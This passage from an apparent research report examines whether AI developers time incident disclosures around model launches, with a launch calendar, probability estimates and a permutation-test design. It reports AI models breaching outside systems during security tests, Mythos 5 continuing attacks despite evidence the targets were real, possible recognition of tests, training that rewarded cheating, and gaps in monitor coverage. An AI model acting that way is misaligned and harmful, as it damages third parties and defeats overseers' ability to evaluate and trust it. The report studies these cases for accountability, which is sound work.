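Meta's wording fits hiding in the herd better than anything Anthropic wrote. Meta described the intrusion as "similar to previously reported instances with other companies" and promised a full account once it had the facts. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement brief and vague. Frenkel, in *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, still found details scarce later in August. Meta may not have published the full account by the end of September. When AISI listed recent incidents in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it linked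 to Anthropic's and OpenAI's own posts but to a Reuters story for Meta.

That list contains nothing from Google or xAI. It isn't a complete register, so AISI may have left out a disclosure from either company. If a company disclosed nothing, there may have been nothing to disclose, or it may not have looked, or it may have looked and not published what it found. Outsiders can't tell which, as in Dye's model of silent firms. A developer that searched 100,000 runs and found no intrusion would gain by publishing that number, because it would distinguish the developer from rivals that hadn't looked.

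### The fourth incident and the launch of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, according to AWS (2026) and tbreak. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on September 9, eight days after the launch. It gave no reason for the date in the introduction or discussion of its post.

On August 31, the day before the launch, Anthropic promised to share more "in the coming weeks" because it wanted its studies to be thorough. That explains the date of the long analysis, but not why Anthropic waited until then to disclose the fourth incident, which it still hadn't studied in depth when it published.

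Anthropic located the overlooked records in August but didn't say when it found the incident in them, which matters for judging the timing of its disclosure. Before publishing, it searched about 481 million further records and had Claude examine 9.2 million of them closely, which probably took at least several days. So Anthropic may well have known about the incident by August 31, when it wrote publicly only about the three incidents from July and AISI's. It could have been trying to reach the affected organisation or checking for a fifth case. The incident also involved an early version of a much older model, so buyers of the new one would have learned less from it than from the Mythos 5 incidents.

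Anthropic had a practical reason to publish its analysis after the launch, because the analysis compared the new model with its predecessor. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The improvement makes good publicity, but the older models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 had lower rates in the same test, at 21% and 12%. Anthropic warned against reading a precise ranking into these results.

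September 9 falls two days outside the window in the launch-window hypothesis, which covers the seven days that begin with the launch. The July disclosure came on the last day of such a window, because Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 on July 24 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*). Anthropic had stopped its cybersecurity tests the day before the launch. SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) on the day Anthropic finished identifying its three intrusions.

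This is weak support for the hypothesis, because to publish before the Opus 5 launch, Anthropic would have had to describe the incidents within a day of finding the first signs, before it had told the victims. Its August 31 post, published one day before a major launch, counts against the hypothesis. In that post, Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally trained models on their private reasoning in some runs and had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as rewarding cheating.

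### Who accepted what

| Organisation | What it wrote about the tester or the test | What it accepted as its own fault |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | A misunderstanding with Irregular left the connection open, and neither company knew | Too little checking and monitoring; it would make repairs as if it alone were responsible |
| AISI, August | It had designed and run the test itself | Open internet access, some faulty instructions, no live monitoring, and a view of the risks that it hadn't updated |
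| OpenAI, August | A misconfiguration in Irregular's test, and incomplete instructions in AISI's | No particular fault, but it promised to review how it works with testers |
| Meta, in Reuters, August | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Nothing |
| Irregular, August | One underlying issue behind its customers' disclosures | An oversight in choosing the fictional company's name, and weak internet controls |
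| Anthropic, September | A misconfigured test by a partner it no longer named | Misaligned models, a mistake in training, and overconfident claims in July |

Meta's statement is the clearest example of what Hood calls an agency strategy. The statement was accurate, since Irregular had made the mistake, but Meta had hired Irregular and supplied the model. AISI accepted the most responsibility in August. As a public body without a model to sell, it had less revenue to protect, and it had run the test alone.

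In its July post, Anthropic accepted blame for how it ran its tests but argued that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software around a model) than to a fault in the model's alignment. Customers buy the model and never see the test, so a testing failure was less damaging to admit than a fault in the model. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted a similar response to AISI's report, in which Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

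By September Anthropic had withdrawn the argument. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident and varied the evidence it saw. The model kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs, and blamed the shallow first analysis on its wish to publish quickly. The short disclosure lag therefore led to a first account that was too favorable to the model.

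The change looks like a staged retreat, from an operational failure in July to a mixture on August 31 and plain misalignment on September 9. But the politicians whom Hood and colleagues studied retreated when the press was hostile, whereas Anthropic had new experiments to justify the change. Anthropic also volunteered that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one with less alignment training, partly because employees found it more usable. Blame avoidance doesn't explain that admission well, because outsiders could hardly have discovered these facts.

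Irregular's account was more favorable to its customers. It wrote that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model. Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5 contradict this, although Irregular was mainly discussing a different incident. Irregular also traced the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic had described three different ones.

A cluster of disclosures can also lead people to blame the wrong party. In *The New York Times*, Frenkel named Irregular as the common factor in all the incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had said three weeks earlier that the Hugging Face attack was separate from Irregular's tests.

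### The analyses of October 23

AISI's incident had embarrassed Anthropic, and within a month the company released a model without AISI's involvement. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. Blame avoidance could explain the decision, since AISI had just published the worst behaviour of Anthropic's model. Restricted access could also explain it, since Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The restriction is plausible because the US had imposed export controls on the previous generation that summer.

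Anthropic and AISI were still coordinating in October. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it was publishing alongside AISI's independent report. Simultaneous publication made it harder for either organisation to choose a day that suited only itself. It also let readers compare the two accounts before either became the accepted version.

AISI (2026) said that while working to make its tests more secure, it also investigated why the model had behaved as it did. The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in simulations even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results. This gave Anthropic's competitors a reason to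 search their own records again.

The two analyses differ on why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Training may have improved them, or they may have become better at recognising a test. Anthropic can claim some credit if training is the reason, but if the models were recognising tests, customers have learned much less about how they will behave on real systems.

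## Testing whether disclosure dates are chosen

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made seven safety disclosures whose dates they could at least partly choose. Three came within a week of a launch by the same company. Whether three is a lot depends on how many launches there were and how close to a launch a disclosure has to be to count.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI developers time disclosures around launches. In the nearest study, Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with securities filings but didn't consider launches. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that the coverage of AI flaws in software vendors' disclosure policies lagged behind academic research and actual incidents. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* models why competing firms launch earlier than would be best for society, but not when they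 disclose bad news.

### A calendar of launches

Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of a launch. A workable rule is to count the first day customers in general could use a new text or coding model, even as a preview. This report excludes audio, image and video models, models that only selected organisations could use, and open-weight models released alongside a closed main line. It also excludes mini, lite, instant, pro and coding versions of a model already on sale. Several models from one developer on the same day count as one launch.

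| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | 31: o3-mini | – | – | – | – |
| Feb 2025 | 27: GPT-4.5 | 24: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5: Gemini 2.0 Pro | – | 17: Grok 3 |
| Mar 2025 | – | – | 25: Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – |
| Apr 2025 | 14: GPT-4.1; 16: o3 | – | 17: Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5: Llama 4 | – |
| May 2025 | – | 22: Claude Opus 4 | – | – | – |
| Jul 2025 | – | – | – | – | 9: Grok 4 |
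| Aug 2025 | 7: GPT-5 | 5: Opus 4.1 | – | – | – |
| Sep 2025 | – | 29: Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | – |
| Oct 2025 | – | 15: Haiku 4.5 | – | – | – |
| Nov 2025 | 12: GPT-5.1 | 24: Opus 4.5 | 18: Gemini 3 Pro | – | 19: Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Dec 2025 | 11: GPT-5.2 | – | 17: Gemini 3 Flash | – | – |
| Feb 2026 | 5: GPT-5.3-Codex | 5: Opus 4.6; 17: Sonnet 4.6 | 19: Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – |
| Mar 2026 | 5: GPT-5.4 | – | – | – | 10: Grok 4.20 |
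| Apr 2026 | 23: GPT-5.5 | 16: Opus 4.7 | – | 8: Muse Spark | – |
| May 2026 | – | 28: Opus 4.8 | 19: Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | 27: Grok 4.3 |
| Jun 2026 | – | 9: Fable 5; 30: Sonnet 5 | – | – | – |
| Jul 2026 | 9: GPT-5.6 | 24: Opus 5 | 21: Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9: Muse Spark 1.1 | 8: Grok 4.5 |
| Aug 2026 | – | – | 13: Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5: Muse coding model | 12: Grok 4.6 |
| Sep 2026 | 3: GPT-6 Astra; 22: GPT-6 Sol; 29: GPT-6.1 Sol | 1: Fable 5.1; 22: Opus 5.5; 28: Sonnet 5.5 | 2: Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2: Muse update | 21: Grok 4.7 |
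| Oct 2026 | 26: GPT-6.1 Terra | 7: Haiku 5.5 | 13: Gemini 4 Argon | 12: Muse Wonder | – |
| Nov 2026 | 17: GPT-6.2 | 9: Fable 5.2 | 10: Gemini 4 Carbon; 12: Hydrogen; 18: Neon | – | – |

Most OpenAI dates come from the software tracker endoflife.date, and Anthropic's come from the tracker's list of Claude models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* provides a check, because the earliest retirement date it gives for each active model is exactly a year after launch. Google's dates come from its own log, which Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* continues into December. Most xAI dates come from SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*. That log omits Grok 4.3, so its date comes from Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3*, and xAI may have released the model earlier.

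Meta's dates were the hardest to find. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) and Fortune (2026) cover the first two Muse launches, and the marketing company Evertune lists the later ones. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as Meta's first model in a year, which confirms the year-long gap in the company's launch dates.

Trackers sometimes get release dates wrong. Evertune puts Llama 4 in April 2026, a year late, while *Timeline of AI and language models* has it in April 2025. For o3-pro, endoflife.date gives April 16, 2025, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce it on June 10. An error of 55 days could easily move a disclosure into or out of a launch window.

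### How often dates coincide by chance

Suppose a developer launches 12 models a year, and people find a disclosure suspicious if it comes within three days of a launch on either side. Each launch then has a seven-day window, and if the windows don't overlap, they cover 84 of 365 days, or 23%. If the developer makes five disclosures on random days, the chance that none falls in a window is 0.77⁵, or 27%, and the chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.23 × 0.77⁴, or 40%. The chance that two or more do is therefore 33%, so a critic who found two such coincidences among five disclosures would have found a pattern that luck alone produces about a third of the time.

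Counting rivals' launches makes coincidences much more common. If 50 launches were scattered at random over a year, about 62% of days would fall within three days of at least one launch (1 − (1 − 7/365)⁵⁰).

The real calendar has 22 launches in 2025 and 40 from January to November 2026.

| Developer | Launches, 2025 | Launches, Jan–Nov 2026 | Share of 2026 days within three days of a launch | Chance that two or more of five random disclosures fall there |
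|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 9 | 19% | 24% |
| Anthropic | 6 | 12 | 25% | 36% |
| Google | 5 | 9 | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | 1 | 5 | 10% | 9% |
| xAI | 3 | 5 | 10% | 9% |
| All five | 22 | 40 | 51% | 83% |

If the 40 launches had been scattered at random, they would have covered 57% of days. They covered only 51% because developers often launch together. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 set off a flurry of announcements in late 2025, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

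Launches were also much more frequent later in the year. From July to November 2026, 27% of days were within three days of an OpenAI launch, 29% were within three days of an Anthropic launch, and 63% were within three days of a launch by any of the five developers. At those rates, we would expect about two of the seven disclosures to fall within three days of a launch by their own developer by chance. Only one did, Anthropic's post of August 31.

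The definition of a launch matters as much as the window. endoflife.date lists OpenAI releases on 24 different days between January and November 2026, including audio and image models. Counting all of them raises OpenAI's coverage from 19% to 39%, so a researcher who chose the definition after seeing the disclosures could double the expected number of coincidences. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* counted 375 releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta over eight years, or about 47 a year. Those four companies had 19 launches in 2025 under the narrower definition used here.

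### Before or after?

The launch-window hypothesis predicts more disclosures in the seven days starting with a launch than in the seven days before it. None of OpenAI's four freely timed disclosures falls in either week around its three biggest launches since July. Including GPT-6 Sol puts one in the week before a launch, because OpenAI published its six incidents on September 16, six days before releasing that model. Anthropic has one disclosure in each week. Together, the two companies have one disclosure in the week starting with a launch and two in the week before, which is slightly against the hypothesis but far too few to support a conclusion.

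If a disclosure near a launch were equally likely to come before or after it, at least one of three disclosures would come after a launch seven times in eight. Four out of four would come after a launch 6% of the time by chance, so a researcher using the usual 5% threshold would need at least five out of five.

A fast launch schedule can also make the comparison impossible. The seven days starting with the launch of GPT-6 Sol, September 22 to 28, are also the seven days before the launch of GPT-6.1 Sol. News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came out on September 28. A newspaper chose that date, but if OpenAI had chosen it, a critic and a defender could each have cited it as evidence. The simplest solution is to leave out overlapping days, as long as the researcher decides this before looking at the disclosures.

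### A permutation test

The binomial calculations above assume that disclosures are independent, but one incident often leads to several posts, as in July and August 2026. A permutation test doesn't need this assumption. It compares the real calendar with many versions in which the disclosures are moved without regard to launches.

For example, a developer might launch on day 10 of a 30-day month, so the window runs from day 7 to day 13. It publishes disclosures on days 11, 12 and 25, two of them inside the window. Shifting all three dates forward together by one day, then by two, and so on, with day 30 followed by day 1, keeps the gaps between them the same. Of the 30 possible positions, including the real one, six put two disclosures inside the window, so the chance of getting at least two there by a random shift is 6/30, or 20%. Treating the three dates as independent would give 14%, which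 is too low because two disclosures a day apart usually fall inside the window together.

With real data, the test would go as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a launch and a disclosure, the length of the window and the result predicted, and publish this before collecting the dates.
2. List the disclosures, and remove system cards and any disclosure that an outsider forced.
3. Count how many of the rest fall in the window. To test the launch-window hypothesis, subtract the number in the week before a launch from the number in the week starting with one.
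4. Slide each developer's disclosures by a random number of weeks, wrapping round at the end of the period, and count again. If one event led several developers to disclose, slide them all by the same amount.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of results, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

Sliding disclosure dates by whole weeks keeps each disclosure on its original weekday. Of the 40 launches in 2026, 34 were on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday and none was at a weekend. This pattern hardly affects a seven-day window, which contains every weekday once. But a three-day window starting with a Tuesday launch contains only working days, so it covers 60% of that week's working days but only 43% of its calendar days. If a researcher moved disclosures to random calendar days, including weekends, the test would underestimate how many disclosures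 fall in the three-day window by chance.

Sliding one developer's disclosures by whole weeks allows only 52 different positions in a year, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/52, or about 2%. Sliding two developers' disclosures independently allows 2,704 combinations.

The test can show only that the timing of disclosures is related to the timing of launches. Companies choosing their dates would produce that pattern, but so would publishing routines and the time needed to investigate, which is why the studies of governments compared foreseeable with unforeseeable news. For AI developers, it would be useful to compare a company's bad news with its neutral research posts. If the neutral posts follow launches as often as the bad news does, the publishing routine is probably the reason. Comparing posts within one company also avoids some of the selection problem in the studies of Friday announcements.

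### How many disclosures a test needs

Suppose chance would put 23% of disclosures in the window and deliberate timing doubles this to 46%. A standard formula gives the number of disclosures needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the one-sided 5% level:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.23 × 0.77) + 0.842 × √(0.46 × 0.54)) / (0.46 − 0.23)]² ≈ 23.4

That rounds up to 24. But the formula is approximate, and because the number of disclosures in the window must be whole, the exact chance with 24 is only 73%. With 28 it is 82%. OpenAI and Anthropic made seven suitable disclosures in three months, but none of their posts in October or November clearly qualifies. At a rate of seven every five months, collecting 28 would take 20 months, and the companies might well change their rules in that time.

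A doubling is also a very large effect. For data breaches, Foerderer and Schuetz found an excess of only 4.44% on busy news days. If launches raised the share of AI disclosures that fall in launch windows by the same proportion, from 23% to about 24%, detecting the increase would take roughly 10,600 disclosures. Testing all five developers' launches together doesn't help, because their windows already cover 51% of days, and doubling that share would take it past 100%.

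The before-and-after comparison needs more data too. If developers published two disclosures after a launch for every one before it, a researcher would need about 54 disclosures from the two weeks around launches to detect the difference. Those weeks covered 36% of OpenAI's days in 2026, so OpenAI would have to publish about 150 disclosures in all. For the next few years, then, a test that finds no difference will be only weak evidence that developers don't time their disclosures.

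### Incidents that nobody hears about

More disclosures wouldn't solve the problem of incidents that developers never disclose. Suppose a developer finishes 30 incident reports over a few years, ten in the week before a launch, ten in the week beginning on launch day and ten at other times. If it publishes each report immediately, the test counts ten disclosures before launches and ten after. If it holds the first ten until after the launch, the counts are zero and 20, which the test would detect. But if it never publishes the reports it finishes near a launch, both counts are zero, and the test couldn't distinguish it from a developer that had nothing to report.

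Lemieux and Abouzeid call such missing cases the "dark figure", a term from criminology. They note that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. If those samples were chosen at random, the monitors would have an 80% chance of missing a failure that occurred in just one sample. Outsiders can find some of what developers miss or withhold. A dataset from the research organisation Transluce moved the earliest known activity of the agents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025.

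Researchers could estimate the number of undisclosed incidents with a method that biologists use to count fish. If outsiders independently find ten incidents and the developer had already disclosed two of them, it has probably disclosed about a fifth of all its incidents. If it has disclosed eight in total, there were probably around 40 incidents overall. This assumes that outsiders are equally likely to find disclosed and undisclosed incidents. Incidents inside a company's own systems are harder to find and easier to keep quiet, so the true number would probably be higher.

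### Uncertain dates

The hypothesis concerns how long a developer withholds what it knows, but usually only the developer knows when it found out. Even the date of the event is often uncertain. Allmendinger and colleagues had a start date for 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents and had to use the incident database's date for the other 865. Treating a database date as the disclosure date would measure when somebody else noticed the incident.

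Records of testing before a launch can narrow the range of dates when a developer could have first learned of a failure. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists when outside testers got access to new models. For example, outsiders began testing versions of GPT-4o in early March 2024, and OpenAI launched it on May 13. If those testers were the first to find a failure, OpenAI can't have known of it before March. But the tested version may differ from the released one, and testers may not work for the whole time they have access.

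Launch dates also vary. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to selected partners on June 26, 2026, 13 days before its general release, according to Evertune. Google gave vetted cybersecurity specialists access to Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before everyone else. According to Google's log, Gemini 2.5 Pro was an experiment or preview for 84 days before the company called it stable. The date can also depend on the country. GovAI found that companies delayed or skipped 11% of releases in the EU.

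A worse problem arises when an incident moves a launch, as may have happened with GPT-6 Astra, because the test assumes that incidents don't affect launch dates.

Launches also create incidents, such as the file deletions by GPT-5.6 that the OECD recorded three days after the model's general release. Millions of new users will find failures that a few hundred testers missed, so some increase in bad news after a launch is unavoidable. Researchers should therefore analyse failures in the new model separately from those in older or internal models.

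Legal deadlines could move disclosure dates earlier or later. Suppose a developer finds a reportable failure five days before a launch, waits until the last day allowed to tell the state, and tells the public at the same time. Under California's 15-day rule, the news comes out ten days after the launch. Under the 72-hour rule that New York will apply from January 2027, it comes out two days before. In a study that combined 2026 and 2027, developers might appear to have become more candid when only the deadline had changed. If several developers learned of a shared fault on the same day, a common deadline could also lead them to disclose it on the same day.

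### Records that would help

California's annual incident summaries should help with missing incidents. If the state reports 12 critical incidents for a year when developers publicly disclosed only three, at least nine were kept secret. But an annual total won't show whether those nine happened near launches. Quarterly totals would be more useful, and they probably wouldn't identify anyone if there were enough reports.

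Developers could help most by dating every step of an incident, from when it began to when managers approved the post about it. Regular reports would make these timelines easier to check. Charnock and colleagues recommend reporting on models used inside a company at fixed intervals, such as every three months, instead of with each release. If a company later dated a serious incident to March, people could ask why its April report had left it out.

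Drafts and messages from lawsuits and investigations could reveal the motive in a particular case, but they would be poor evidence of how often companies choose convenient dates, because people sue and investigate mainly when they already suspect something. A researcher who combined such cases with ordinary disclosures would overestimate the frequency.

Using launches announced in advance would avoid much of the problem of moving dates. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 2026, around its annual developer conference. It sets the conference date months ahead, so it can't have chosen that date to cover an incident that happened in May. Researchers should use the announced date even if the launch slips, because the developer may have postponed it for reasons connected with the incident.

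A launch announcement is much less useful without a date. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported on November 11 that xAI planned to release the model to some users, and Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) found on November 29 that the model still had no release date. If xAI disclosed an incident between those two dates, nobody outside the company could tell whether the disclosure came a week or two months before the planned launch.
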